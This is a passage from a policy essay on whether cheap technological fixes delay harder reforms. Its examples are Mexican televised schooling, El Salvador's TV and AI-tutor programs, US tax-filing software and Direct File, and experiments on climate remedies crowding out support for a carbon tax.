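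The savings came largely from employing fewer teachers, and governments sometimes cut spending too far. In 2001 an estimated 40% of the classroom teachers had no formal training for the job. A survey in 2002–03 found that 10% of telesecundarias had no electricity, which the televised lessons required. Still, Fabregas and Navarro-Sola estimate that the benefits of the whole expansion were at least three times its costs.

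### Did it delay ordinary schools?

A telesecundaria can be much better than nothing and still be the reason a village never gets an ordinary school. The strongest evidence that telesecundarias delayed ordinary schools comes from 1993, when the constitutional amendment obliged governments to provide a school place for every child. This could have forced them to train and post thousands of specialist teachers, but telesecundarias let them meet the obligation at about half the cost. However, legislators may have passed the amendment only because this cheaper option already existed, in which case television made the reform possible as well as limiting it.

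Fabregas and Navarro-Sola checked whether governments were building ordinary schools in the same places and at the same time as telesecundarias, because this would have distorted their estimates. They found no sign of it in the construction records. Nobody knows what the states would have built without television, so telesecundarias may have taken the place of ordinary schools that would otherwise have been built, or there may never have been any plans to build them there.

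It is more plausible that telesecundarias delayed ordinary schools in towns than in villages. A hamlet with 76 pupils could hardly have supported 22 teachers under any government. But telesecundarias also spread to places that could have. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola ranked municipalities by the share of their workers in services, a rough measure of development. In the second-highest fifth, about 60% of municipalities already had an ordinary secondary school in 1980, yet about 40% went on to build telesecundarias in large numbers. In the more developed half of the country, some pupils seem to have switched from ordinary schools. The switch doesn't appear to have hurt them, since earnings rose by 403 pesos a month in these areas, compared with 121 in the more agricultural ones.

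Telesecundaria may have begun as a stopgap, but it has lasted a very long time. Ordinary schools cost about twice as much per pupil, so moving its 1.4 million pupils into them would roughly double what Mexico spends on their education. The cost would probably be even higher in villages, where each specialist teacher would teach only a few classes. Adding another telesecundaria is cheap because the studios and satellite network already exist, an example of increasing returns. Parents with a school nearby also have less reason to campaign for a better one, although there is little direct evidence of this.

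This lock-in is fairly mild. A telesecundaria already has classrooms, pupils and a teacher, and a government with more money could add specialists one at a time. So Telesecundaria may have delayed ordinary schools in some places, but it has not ruled them out. Mexico plans to keep the same basic model for older pupils. The government is turning Telebachillerato, the upper-secondary version, into a "Ciberbachillerato" for small and remote communities, with 130 new sites in 2026 and teachers on hand to support pupils, El Cronista reports.

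### El Salvador's television reform

El Salvador used television to change schools that already existed. Its education minister, Walter Béneke, had been ambassador to Japan and admired educational broadcasting there. He wanted to give many more young people the schooling that industrial jobs required, faster than the country could train teachers. In 1969, with American aid, the ministry began broadcasting lessons to the seventh grade and soon added the eighth and ninth. It also rewrote the curriculum, retrained teachers and abolished fees for these grades. By 1971, according to Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, more than 80% of secondary schools had television sets.

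The teachers' union, ANDES, held national strikes in 1968 and 1971, mainly over health care, pensions and pay, so the strikes are weak evidence that teachers opposed televised lessons. But many teachers also resented a reform that the ministry had designed without them. Qualified teachers had to follow the content and pace of each broadcast, which they could not pause.

A team from Stanford University evaluated the reform in its first years. Pupils with televised lessons usually improved more on tests of general ability than pupils without them, but the results in particular subjects were less consistent. Teachers and pupils became less enthusiastic about the broadcasts as the novelty wore off. Television had arrived along with retrained teachers and new materials, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the broadcasts.

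The broadcasts became less central to teaching in El Salvador during the 1970s, and the country eventually abandoned the system. Ivory Coast, which put televised lessons into all its primary classrooms in the same decade, also cancelled them after practical problems and opposition from teachers. Mexico may have kept its televised lessons because most telesecundarias opened where there were no secondary teachers to object. El Salvador later tried television again on a smaller scale with Teleaprendizaje, a version of the Mexican model.

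El Salvador introduced television in the same package as the new curriculum, the retraining and the end of fees, so it is hard to argue that television displaced reform there. The prospect of television also helped attract the foreign money that paid for the package. It is not known whether the government would otherwise have spent more on teachers' pay and pensions.

### Grok and the AI tutors

xAI and President Nayib Bukele's government announced an even more ambitious agreement to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years.

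By late 2026 El Salvador had delivered part of something similar. A reform supported by the World Bank, which provides virtual tutors for pupils and new support tools for teachers, began in ten schools in 2024, more than a year before the xAI agreement. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was extending it to 1,000 schools, aiming to reach about 500,000 pupils. It is unclear how many of these schools use Grok, but Bukele has encouraged the connection. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in August he replied to a post by Musk about Grok in Salvadoran schools by promising "fantastic news".

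In September, Bukele announced that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had reached the level of Germany and Sweden on PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). After criticism, he clarified that the results came from a pilot and were not the national average (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). The pilot had also included teacher training, new teaching methods and closer tracking of pupils' progress (Graterol, *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*). The scores may well have risen, but nobody can say how much the AI contributed, which is the same problem El Salvador had with television half a century ago. It would also help to know how the government chose the 171 schools and how well their pupils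 were doing beforehand.

Research from elsewhere offers only limited guidance. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong causal evidence. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates with AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Another study found that after the release of ChatGPT, students in an online mathematics course began spending less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, and did relatively worse on the pasteable problems in supervised exams.

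An AI tool meant to support teachers lowered achievement among the pupils of weaker teachers, perhaps because those teachers were less able to judge and adapt its suggestions. This result matters especially for a country short of good teachers. In an earlier study, by contrast, weaker tutors benefited most from AI advice during lessons. Most of the research on students comes from universities, and none of it yet shows whether gains last. A ministry can't learn from it what would happen to a thirteen-year-old whose school has Grok and never hires a mathematics teacher.

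So far there is no good evidence that El Salvador is using AI to avoid spending on schools. Gómez Villegas (2026), in *El Salvador alcanza niveles educativos de Suecia y Alemania con 171 escuelas*, reports that the government has announced education investment of more than $3 billion a year, over 8% of national income. If it spends that much, the AI tutors will have come with more money for education, much as television did. It is unclear how the number of teachers has changed. If the tutors disappoint, that number will matter more than the budget, because a ministry that cancels its chatbot contract will still need years to train the teachers it did not hire.

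## Tax software and the simpler tax return that the United States did not adopt

American tax software, unlike Mexico's televised lessons, belongs to companies that would lose customers if the government simplified tax filing itself. Most Americans have to work out their own income tax every year, although employers and banks have already reported much of their income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS estimated that the average filer spent 11 hours and $210 on the return for 2019. Programs such as Intuit's TurboTax ask questions in plain language and calculate the tax. Under return-free filing, the tax authority fills in the return from information it already has and sends it to the taxpayer to approve or correct.

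Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022) report in *Automatic Tax Filing* that governments in 33 of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, fill in at least part of the tax return. In Spain, over 70% of taxpayers were getting a pre-filled return by about 2011, and half of those returns needed no changes. In Britain, the tax that employers deduct from pay is usually exact, so most people never file. Such systems are easier to run where tax law is simple. The countries that send out completed returns mostly tax each person separately and allow few deductions, whereas an American's tax depends on marriage, children and a long list of deductions and credits.

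### How many returns the IRS could fill in

Goodman and colleagues tried to reproduce 358,800 American tax returns for 2019 using only the previous year's return and what employers, banks and others had reported. Scaled up nationwide, the tax they calculated was within $100 of what the taxpayer had reported for 66 million returns. They also looked for anything that would make a pre-filled return wrong, such as a new baby or a gift to charity, and found no such problem with 75 million returns. By these two measures, the IRS could have filled in 42 to 48% of returns correctly.

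More than half of taxpayers would still have had to do something, though most of those whose returns failed the second check had only one item to correct. The success rate was 60 to 80% for the poorest tenth of filers and 10 to 30% for the richest. The IRS could complete mainly the returns that are cheapest to prepare privately, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution objects in *Automatic Tax Filing?* (2022), but over 40% of the people with such returns had used a paid preparer. The estimate also assumes that the IRS gets every report in time, which would require earlier deadlines for employers and banks or a later one for taxpayers.

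California tried the idea with its state income tax. Between 2003 and 2005 it mailed a completed "ReadyReturn" to about 50,000 people a year. Only a fifth of them used it, but those who did liked it, and the state expanded the programme until 2013, then dropped it.

### The promise not to compete

In 2002 President George W. Bush's budget office proposed that the IRS offer a free way to file online. Taxpayers would still have filled in their own returns, but the IRS would have had software to build on. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that obtained internal company documents, reported in 2019 that the plan failed after Intuit lobbied Congress and the White House and members of Congress accused the IRS of secretly planning to undercut an industry. The IRS commissioner, Charles Rossotti, also opposed the plan because he expected millions of questions about the software and no money to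 hire people to answer them.

The result was Free File, an agreement in which a group of software companies would offer free federal filing to 60% of taxpayers and the IRS promised that it would "not compete" with them. Displacement is rarely written into a contract, as it was here. Given Rossotti's doubts, the original plan might have failed anyway, but the promise made it much harder to revive.

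Free File was briefly popular. A small company, TaxAct, opened its free offer to everyone, its larger rivals did the same, and about 5 million people used the programme in 2005. Intuit complained to Congress that Free File was supposed to serve the disadvantaged. The companies could not agree to restrict free offers, because the Justice Department considered that likely price fixing. But the IRS could legally impose a limit, and it barred anyone with an income above $50,000. An IRS official said the free offers might otherwise have put many of the companies out of business.

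By 2019 only 2.8 million people were using Free File. An audit cited in the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) found that 14.1 million people who qualified for Free File paid for commercial tax preparation in that year's filing season, and that 9 million of them did not know about the program or how to reach it. Intuit and its main rival, H&R Block, had hidden their Free File pages from search engines.

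### The companies' defence of Free File

A slide shown to Intuit's board in 2007 summed up a decade of proposals for IRS software or return-free filing with the words "All were stopped." Barack Obama, then running for president, promised simpler returns that year, and Intuit planned to have Congress forbid the IRS to spend money on them. Within a few years, Congress had barred the agency from using funds "to provide to any person a proposed final return or statement", which nearly defines return-free filing. In April 2019 the House voted unanimously to make Free File permanent, but Congress dropped the provision after ProPublica reported on the tax software companies' tactics. At the end of that year, the IRS and the companies removed the IRS's promise not to compete from their agreement.

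Fortune (2023) reported that Intuit had spent $25.6 million on federal lobbying since 2006 and H&R Block about $9.6 million. These totals include lobbying on every subject, because the law does not require companies to report spending by issue. Even so, they were small compared with the revenue at stake. ProPublica estimated that TurboTax earned more than $1.5 billion a year from customers who could have used Free File.

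Free File also let skills at the IRS decay. The Economic Security Project's *Direct File fact graph*, by people who later built the government's own service, says the companies had handled both the design and legal analysis of filing software for two decades. The IRS had to learn this work almost from scratch.

### Direct File

A different technological fix helped revive the reform. In 2021 poor families needed a simple way to claim a larger child tax credit, and the government asked a non-profit, Code for America, to build one. According to the Economic Security Project's *The Future of Tax Filing* (2026), the experience made officials want software of their own. Intuit's departure from Free File that July strengthened their case. Congress paid for a study in 2022, and the IRS opened Direct File to the public in March 2024.

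Direct File worked much like commercial software and served people with fairly simple finances. It was not return-free filing, although in 2025 it began to import some wage and interest data.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating states | 12 | 25 |
| Taxpayers eligible | 19 million | 32 million |
| People registered | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Returns accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Reported cost | $31.8 million | $41 million |
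| Cost per return | $226 | $138 |

Smith and Zucker (2026), who both worked on Direct File, report in *Reviving Direct File* that 94% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The surveys did not include people who had given up on it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found in *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026) that 59% of those who registered in 2025 did not file a return through Direct File. Some had discovered that they were not eligible.

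The cost per return was high mainly because there were so few returns. Before the launch, the IRS estimated that 5 million simple returns would cost $64.3 million a year and 10 million would cost $103.6 million. These estimates imply a fixed cost of about $25 million a year, plus a little under $8 for each return. At those rates, 296,531 returns would have cost about $92 each even if everything had gone to plan, and 25 million would have cost less than $9 each. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *This Tax Day, Direct File Should Stay Dead* points out that government auditors found no documentation behind the IRS's estimates. The reported costs also left out some support staff, so it is uncertain how cheap a larger service would have been.

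The Trump administration stopped developing Direct File in mid-March 2025, during its second season. Moynihan (2026) writes in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?* that Sam Corcos, an official from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, ordered the program's end after meeting representatives of the tax industry. The Treasury announced the suspension in October, citing low use and high cost. Intuit and H&R Block had spent more than $7 million on lobbying that year. But Republicans had opposed Direct File from the start, and its builders thought it was doomed once Democrats lost the 2024 election.

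The companies probably did more damage through the delay that began in 2002. Smith and Zucker argue that Direct File did not last long enough for Americans to rely on it and fight to keep it. Free File had two decades to gain defenders. Moynihan notes that the same administration kept recent improvements to online passport renewal and student-aid applications, where no powerful industry opposed better government services.

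### Filing in 2026 and 2027

Direct File was not available in the 2026 filing season. Free File offered guided software to people with incomes up to $89,000 and basic electronic forms to everyone, according to Hooray News' *IRS Free File Has an $89,000 Income Cap* (2026). In March 2026, 160 members of Congress introduced a bill to revive Direct File, according to Legis1's *Intuit Ramps Up Lobbying Spend in First Quarter* (2026), but the service was still closed in late November. Free File returns in January 2027, according to Paluzzi's *VITA Free Tax Preparation, TCE, and IRS Free File* (2026), and its current agreement runs until October 2029. The IRS is also promoting a new app that gives access to free filing options, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Urges Taxpayers to Get Ready Now for 2027 Filing Season* (2026).

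Meanwhile, commercial software has become cheaper. In October 2026 Intuit relaunched Credit Karma Tax, which charges nothing for a federal return of any complexity and $15 for a state return (Bramwell, 2026, *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*). *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the service has AI tools to guide users and can pre-fill returns from financial data it already holds. Intuit spent years opposing government proposals to offer the same kind of convenience.

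### Should the tax collector fill in the return?

Intuit argues that people can already file for free, and that a tax collector who also prepares returns has a conflict of interest. Goodman and colleagues' figures give this some support. When the pre-filled tax was wrong, it was too high about two-thirds of the time, typically by $1,700, assuming the taxpayers had reported correctly. Someone who approved such a return without checking it would overpay. Even among single people with no children, no income besides wages and no unusual deductions, about a fifth of the pre-filled returns were wrong.

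These are good reasons to start with the simplest returns and make corrections easy, but weaker reasons to keep the IRS out altogether, because software companies also have conflicts of interest. Former TurboTax designers told ProPublica that the program asked for payment only once people were too far into their returns to want to start again. Intuit has denied wrongdoing.

Anti-tax groups object that effortless filing would hide the cost of government. People who spend a weekend on their taxes know how much tax they pay and may resist paying more. This is a fair criticism of the British system, where most people never see a return. It is less convincing against a pre-filled return, which still shows the total. Commercial software also makes filing easier, yet Grover Norquist, the best-known American anti-tax activist, has consistently supported Intuit's position.

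### Does easy filing keep the law complicated?

The anti-tax argument depends on the assumption that people who suffer from tax forms put pressure on politicians. If so, software may be one reason that tax law stays complicated. If Congress adds a credit that shrinks as income rises, someone filing by hand has another page of arithmetic, but someone with software only has to answer another question. Fewer voters complain, so Congress finds it easier to add the next credit, and each addition makes it harder to file without software. Mark Forman, who led the 2002 proposal, described tax preparation as an industry "that lives off the complexity of the tax code".

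Direct evidence that software has made the law more complex is hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Studies that Goodman and colleagues cite estimate that 45% of taxpayers had straightforward income and took only the standard deduction in 1992, compared with 40% in 2001. This small fall fits the argument, since TurboTax was spreading at the time. But in 2017, when tax software was widespread, Congress passed a law that sharply reduced the number of people who itemize their deductions. That law also added a complicated new deduction for business income, so it did not clearly make taxes simpler.

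Software has also relieved much less pressure for reform than the argument requires. People still spend many hours on their taxes, and many would like the government to do the work. In a 2023 survey of 1,000 taxpayers, 37% chose a return completed by the IRS and 15% chose Direct File, even when they could have used their usual software for free. Organised opposition therefore seems to explain the lack of reform better than taxpayer satisfaction does.

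AI assistants could strengthen the argument by removing most of the remaining work. Direct File offered a small example. Its eligibility rules confused people, so the IRS added a chatbot, which handled 68% of more than 16,000 enquiries without a human. The rules stayed as complicated as before. An assistant that filled in a forty-page application for housing benefit or a building permit could likewise reduce complaints about the form. But making it easier to apply might also lead to so many applications that officials simplify the rules. There is little evidence yet for either outcome. If companies come to make their money from benefit forms, however, they will have the same reason to defend them that Intuit had to defend tax returns.

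Even an excellent assistant would leave out people who never file, because it can help only those who know to open it. Goodman and colleagues estimate that 11 million Americans who filed no return for 2019 were owed a total of $8.3 billion. Under return-free filing, the government could send them a completed claim.

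## Climate remedies: experiments on whether an easy option weakens support for a hard one

We can't know whether Congress would have adopted return-free filing in the last twenty years without Free File. Climate remedies allow a cleaner test. Researchers can randomly offer an easy remedy to some people and not to others, then compare how many in each group support a harder policy such as a carbon tax. If the offer lowers support for the tax, the easy remedy has crowded out the hard one. Several teams have run such experiments since the mid-2010s, and their results disagree.

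### The remedies

A carbon tax charges people and companies for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. At $40 a ton, it adds about 35 cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. Economists widely regard it as the most effective way to cut emissions, but voters notice the cost. Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025) point out that only about 25% of the world's emissions carry a price, and that the price is usually lower than the damage the emissions do.

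One easier remedy is a green default, in which an electricity company enrols its customers in a renewable plan unless they opt out. This is a nudge, a policy that steers people without restricting their choices. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) gives another example, an energy bill that compares a household's use with its neighbours'. A green default is not really a device, but it works much like Weinberg's fixes because one decision by a company or regulator replaces a decision by every household.

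Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it underground or in the ocean. Solar geoengineering would reflect a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere or brightening clouds over the sea. It could cool the planet quickly and fairly cheaply, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep making the oceans more acidic.

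Supporters typically present geoengineering as an emergency measure that provides "vital breathing space" for faster emission cuts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025). Weinberg made the same claim about technological fixes in general. Opponents expect mitigation deterrence, in which people do less to cut emissions because they count on another remedy. Many researchers call this moral hazard, after the insured homeowner who takes less care to prevent a fire.

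Solar geoengineering could also produce a severe lock-in. If governments reflected sunlight for thirty years while emissions kept rising, they would have to continue, because stopping would quickly bring on the warming they had been holding back.

### A carbon tax with and without a green default

The behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on crowding out in 2019. They recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that the economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularise nudges, had pointed out the lack of evidence for crowding out.

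In their first experiment, 201 people read about a green default and a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and were then asked to imagine being policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, with or without the default. Since everyone had read about both policies and the second group was free to choose both, the drop came from having the default as an option.

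To test whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers paired the tax with an unrelated nudge, which enrols employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. The pension default had no effect on support for the tax, while the green default reduced support from 45% to 26%.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone | Support when a default was also on offer |
|---|---|---|
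| First experiment, green default | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with 800 people, green default | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, stressing the cost of the tax | 46% | 38% |
| Second experiment, green default | 45% | 26% |
| Second experiment, pension default | 44% | 44% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the repeat with 800 people, each of the two gaps was small enough to be due to chance. But support for the tax fell every time the researchers offered the green default, and the experiments together leave little doubt that the default caused the drop in this setting.

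The order of the questions also mattered. In a later experiment, 61% of people supported the tax when asked about it first, but only 43% did after deciding on the default. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the default. A pension default reduced support for expanding Social Security by a similar amount. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the carbon tax fell from 76% to 59% when the default came first.

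Participants generally thought the default would work at least as well as the tax and hurt much less. Dropping the tax would have been sensible if they had been right, so the last experiment told some of them that the default would have only a small effect, because most emissions come from other sources. Among these people, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the default without this information and 70% of those who considered the tax first. Support for the default barely changed. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the tax just as much.

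These results fit the false-hope route to displacement. They also suggest a simple precaution, which is for a government that introduces a green default to be frank about how little it achieves. But false beliefs explain only part of the effect, because the default also weakened support for the tax among some people who knew that the tax would do more.

### Reading about solar geoengineering

Earlier experiments on whether solar geoengineering weakens support for other climate policies had mixed results, although it might seem more likely to crowd out a carbon tax because it promises to cool the whole planet. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reviews one experiment in which reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, another in which it increased support for a carbon tax, and a British one in which it had no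 effect on willingness to pay taxes.

They suspected that differences in method were partly to blame and designed their own study to avoid the usual weaknesses. They recruited Americans for a study of "current topics", so that participants would not guess its purpose, and analysed answers from 2,284 of them. Everyone read one text about abortion, one about gene editing, and a third about either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give this money to a charity.

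Of those who had read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other two groups. Reading about it also made no detectable difference to the size of donations, clicks on a climate petition, or people's intentions to reduce their own emissions.

The study rules out a change of five percentage points in the share of people who donated. This offers limited reassurance, because the stakes were tiny and so few people gave to the climate charity that a fall of only two points would mean losing about one donor in seven.

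The question about a carbon tax is easier to compare with the green-default experiments. Support averaged 3.71 out of 5 among people who had read about solar geoengineering and about 3.8 in the other groups, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to rule out a fall as large as 0.21 points, which is about half the average effect of the green default, relative to how much people's answers varied. So if reading about solar geoengineering weakens support for a carbon tax at all, it probably does so much less than offering a green default does.

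Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested real behaviour on a much larger scale. In 2018 and 2019, they ran Facebook advertisements for a big American environmental group, reaching about 340,000 users. Some advertisements promoted clean technology or emission cuts, and others mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon removal. In the first campaign, mentioning solar geoengineering made little difference to how many people liked the group's page.

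The results were less clear when the advertisements asked people to sign up for a newsletter. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after seeing an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89 to 1.32% after seeing one about carbon removal or solar geoengineering. Moderates also signed up less often after seeing advertisements about these alternatives, especially if they mentioned carbon removal. Conservatives showed no clear difference.

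Losing around half of the liberal sign-ups is a large effect but weak evidence of crowding out. Some advertisements presented the new remedies as worth exploring, while others warned people not to be "distracted" by them and asked for help cutting emissions. Both kinds lost about the same number of sign-ups. If liberals had been switching to an easier option, the advertisements that promoted it should have done better. The advertisements about the new remedies were also longer, and the idea of blocking sunlight may have put people off. Most of the differences disappeared when Merk and Wagner asked for likes instead of sign-ups.

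### Games in which another player can use the technology

One country could use solar geoengineering without other countries' consent, a danger that an individual reading a text does not face. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) studied this danger with a game that 120 students played for money in groups of three. Each student had 100 tokens a round and could spend some on protecting the group from a coming loss. This spending stood for cutting emissions. After five rounds, some groups also got a free technology that would reduce whatever loss remained.

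Players with the technology spent an average of 41 tokens on protection, while players without it spent 33, probably because the technology could also do harm. Players differed in how much of it suited them, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Spending more on protection reduced the need for the technology, which made it less likely that another player would use too much.

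*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports a second game, which varied the risk. In it, 104 people played in groups of four, and a group that contributed 100 tokens was completely safe. If the group fell short, any member could use a free technology that would either prevent the whole loss or fail and wipe out everyone's remaining tokens. Players knew the odds in advance.

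| | No technology | 10% chance of working | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution by a group, in tokens | 78 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 65 |
| Groups that reached complete safety | 8% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 8% |

A dangerous technology led players to cooperate more, apparently because they feared someone would use it. When the technology had a 90% chance of working, this fear seems to have disappeared. About 80% of players were then willing to use it, and contributions fell by 13 tokens. The fall was not statistically significant, but only 48 people played the version with the technology, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

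If the pattern is real, more reliable geoengineering would lead to smaller emission cuts. People might work harder to avoid needing a dangerous remedy but relax once engineers had made it reliable. Even so, the players still contributed 65 tokens toward protection when the technology was 90% reliable, although standard economic theory predicted that they would contribute nothing.

### Lifestyle changes in Australia and Iran

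Experiments on unthreatening climate remedies suggest that safety alone is not enough to make one remedy crowd out support for another. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) asked people how effective various climate measures would be. Some saw mainly changes in personal behaviour, and others saw mainly government measures such as regulation. The first experiment involved 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students. In the second, about 625 members of the Australian public either saw only one type of measure or took a science quiz.

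Afterwards, everyone answered questions about taxes, public transport and other government policies. Support for these policies was high in both countries, and the measures people had seen made no detectable difference to it. Those who had read about personal changes did not place less responsibility on the government.

In one contrary result, Australians who said they often came across individual solutions in daily life were somewhat less supportive of climate policy. This is a correlation, so it may reflect where these people get their news. They were also less likely to believe that individual action could replace government policy, which is hard to reconcile with crowding out.

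### Why the results differ

Hagmann and colleagues had participants choose whether to adopt a painful policy when a painless one was available for the same problem. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate policies, and someone can rate recycling and a carbon tax highly without giving up either. Legislatures encounter both situations. A committee with time for only one climate bill faces something like the choice in Hagmann's green-default experiments, whereas a party writing a long manifesto can easily include both policies.

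The information people receive about a remedy probably matters too. The text that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used described the risks of solar geoengineering as well as its benefits. This may have prevented crowding out, just as the warning about the green default's small effect did. Politicians and companies promoting a remedy have less reason to mention its limits.

Ghasemi and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Participants in the American experiments may have been more inclined to think that adopting one kind of policy means doing less of another. In one set of American studies from 2023, participants also had to propose policies before answering the main questions, which may have led them to repeat what they had just read.

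Together, the experiments suggest that an easy remedy is most likely to crowd out a hard one when it looks safe and effective and when people consider the two as alternatives. But this conclusion comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways. A direct test would offer the same people a green default and solar geoengineering under the same conditions.

### Faith in technology among the Dutch

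An experiment lasts a few minutes, but faith in technology may build up over years. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* estimates the effect of this faith from a survey of 23,395 people in the Netherlands. Techno-optimists, as it defines them, believe that technological innovation alone is enough to deal with climate change. It estimates that this belief makes people 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their monthly income to address the problem. The effect is much smaller on the political right, where few people are willing to pay in any case.

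The study did not randomly assign optimism, so its causal claim depends on a structural causal model. Researchers using this method first set out which factors they think influence which others, then compare people who are alike in the factors that could affect both optimism and willingness to pay. For example, if young people are more optimistic about technology and also have less money to spare, comparing people of the same age keeps age from distorting the estimate. The estimate is correct only if the model includes every important factor of this kind and has the direction of each influence right.

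The causation may run the other way, since people who don't want to pay have a motive to believe that technology will make payment unnecessary. Hagmann and colleagues suspected that some of their participants overrated the green default for the same reason. A sense of unfairness could also affect both attitudes. Someone who thinks that climate policy spares big polluters might refuse to pay and also prefer a solution that requires nothing from households. NL Times' *Dutch think climate policy spares major polluters, want to contribute less* (2026) reports that most Dutch people consider climate policy unjust and that their willingness to contribute is falling.

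A large sample makes the estimate more precise but does not answer these questions. A related survey of scientists, *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, has the same problem. The Dutch result is a reason to suspect that faith in technology weakens support for demanding action, but it is weaker evidence than a good experiment.

### Praise for AI's environmental benefits

AI companies often present their technology as a remedy for climate change. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how such claims affect opinion in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read about AI's environmental benefits, particularly the energy it can save in buildings. Another read about the electricity AI consumes, and a third read nothing. Participants then gave their views on several policies, on scales from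 −100 to 100.

Praise for AI raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. It also seemed to reduce support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, but by only 4 points, from an average of about 42 among people who read nothing. The abstract reports this fall without qualification, but the result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. If praise had no effect, chance would still produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time.

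The experiment therefore gives good evidence that praise makes people more willing to subsidise AI, but only weak evidence that it makes them less willing to regulate it. The comparison is also uneven, because the favourable text and the subsidies were both about saving energy in buildings, while the regulation concerned AI companies in general. Reading about AI's electricity use raised support for regulation by 5 points, which did pass the 5% threshold. Even if the fall after praise was real, support for regulation stayed well above neutral.

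Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether praise for AI reduces support for a carbon tax. Such a test would more closely parallel the green-default experiments, since a voter who expects AI to solve climate change might see less need for the tax.

### From public opinion to government plans

Public support alone does not determine whether a law passes, as the history of return-free filing shows. Similarly, countries whose citizens are more willing to pay for climate action have not pledged significantly larger emission cuts than others. Lobbying, elections and the state of the economy also affect how legislators vote. None of the experiments measured what a legislature did after a new remedy became available.

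Politicians may also act on a mistaken belief that crowding out is happening. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate-disaster game in which some players acted as citizens and others as policymakers. The citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering became available, but the policymakers to some extent expected them to. Merk and Wagner likewise think that politicians' beliefs about the public, along with vested interests, may matter more than the public's reaction. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein have argued that companies can encourage the idea that individuals should solve the problem, for example through campaigns on personal carbon footprints.

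Carbon removal gives politicians a more direct temptation, because they can include it in their plans before anyone has built it. Suppose a country's fair share of the world's remaining emissions is 1,000 million tons. Its government plans to emit 1,300 million tons and remove 300 million in the 2050s. The plan meets the target on paper and lets the government keep several power stations open for another decade. If removal then proves too expensive, the extra 300 million tons will already be in the air, and the country can no longer meet its original target even if it closes the power stations.

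Evidence that governments behave this way is thin. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, write that few countries openly plan to exceed their fair share of emissions, but that many could be said to do so implicitly. They worry most about countries with no plans for near-term cuts. Their report comes from Carbon Gap, which wants to expand carbon removal and so has little reason to exaggerate its dangers.

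Even so, a government without a plan for early cuts might have had no plan anyway. Showing that carbon removal was responsible would require finding a specific measure, such as a date for closing coal plants, that a government weakened because it expected to remove the carbon later. Höglund and colleagues recommend a safeguard that does not depend on such proof, in which governments set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a promise to remove a ton in 2050 could not justify emitting an extra ton today.

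## Risk scores and the reform of cash bail

Unlike the climate experiments, American bail reform provides a record of government decisions. Since 2011, several states have used similar risk scores in their courts but changed their bail laws by very different amounts.

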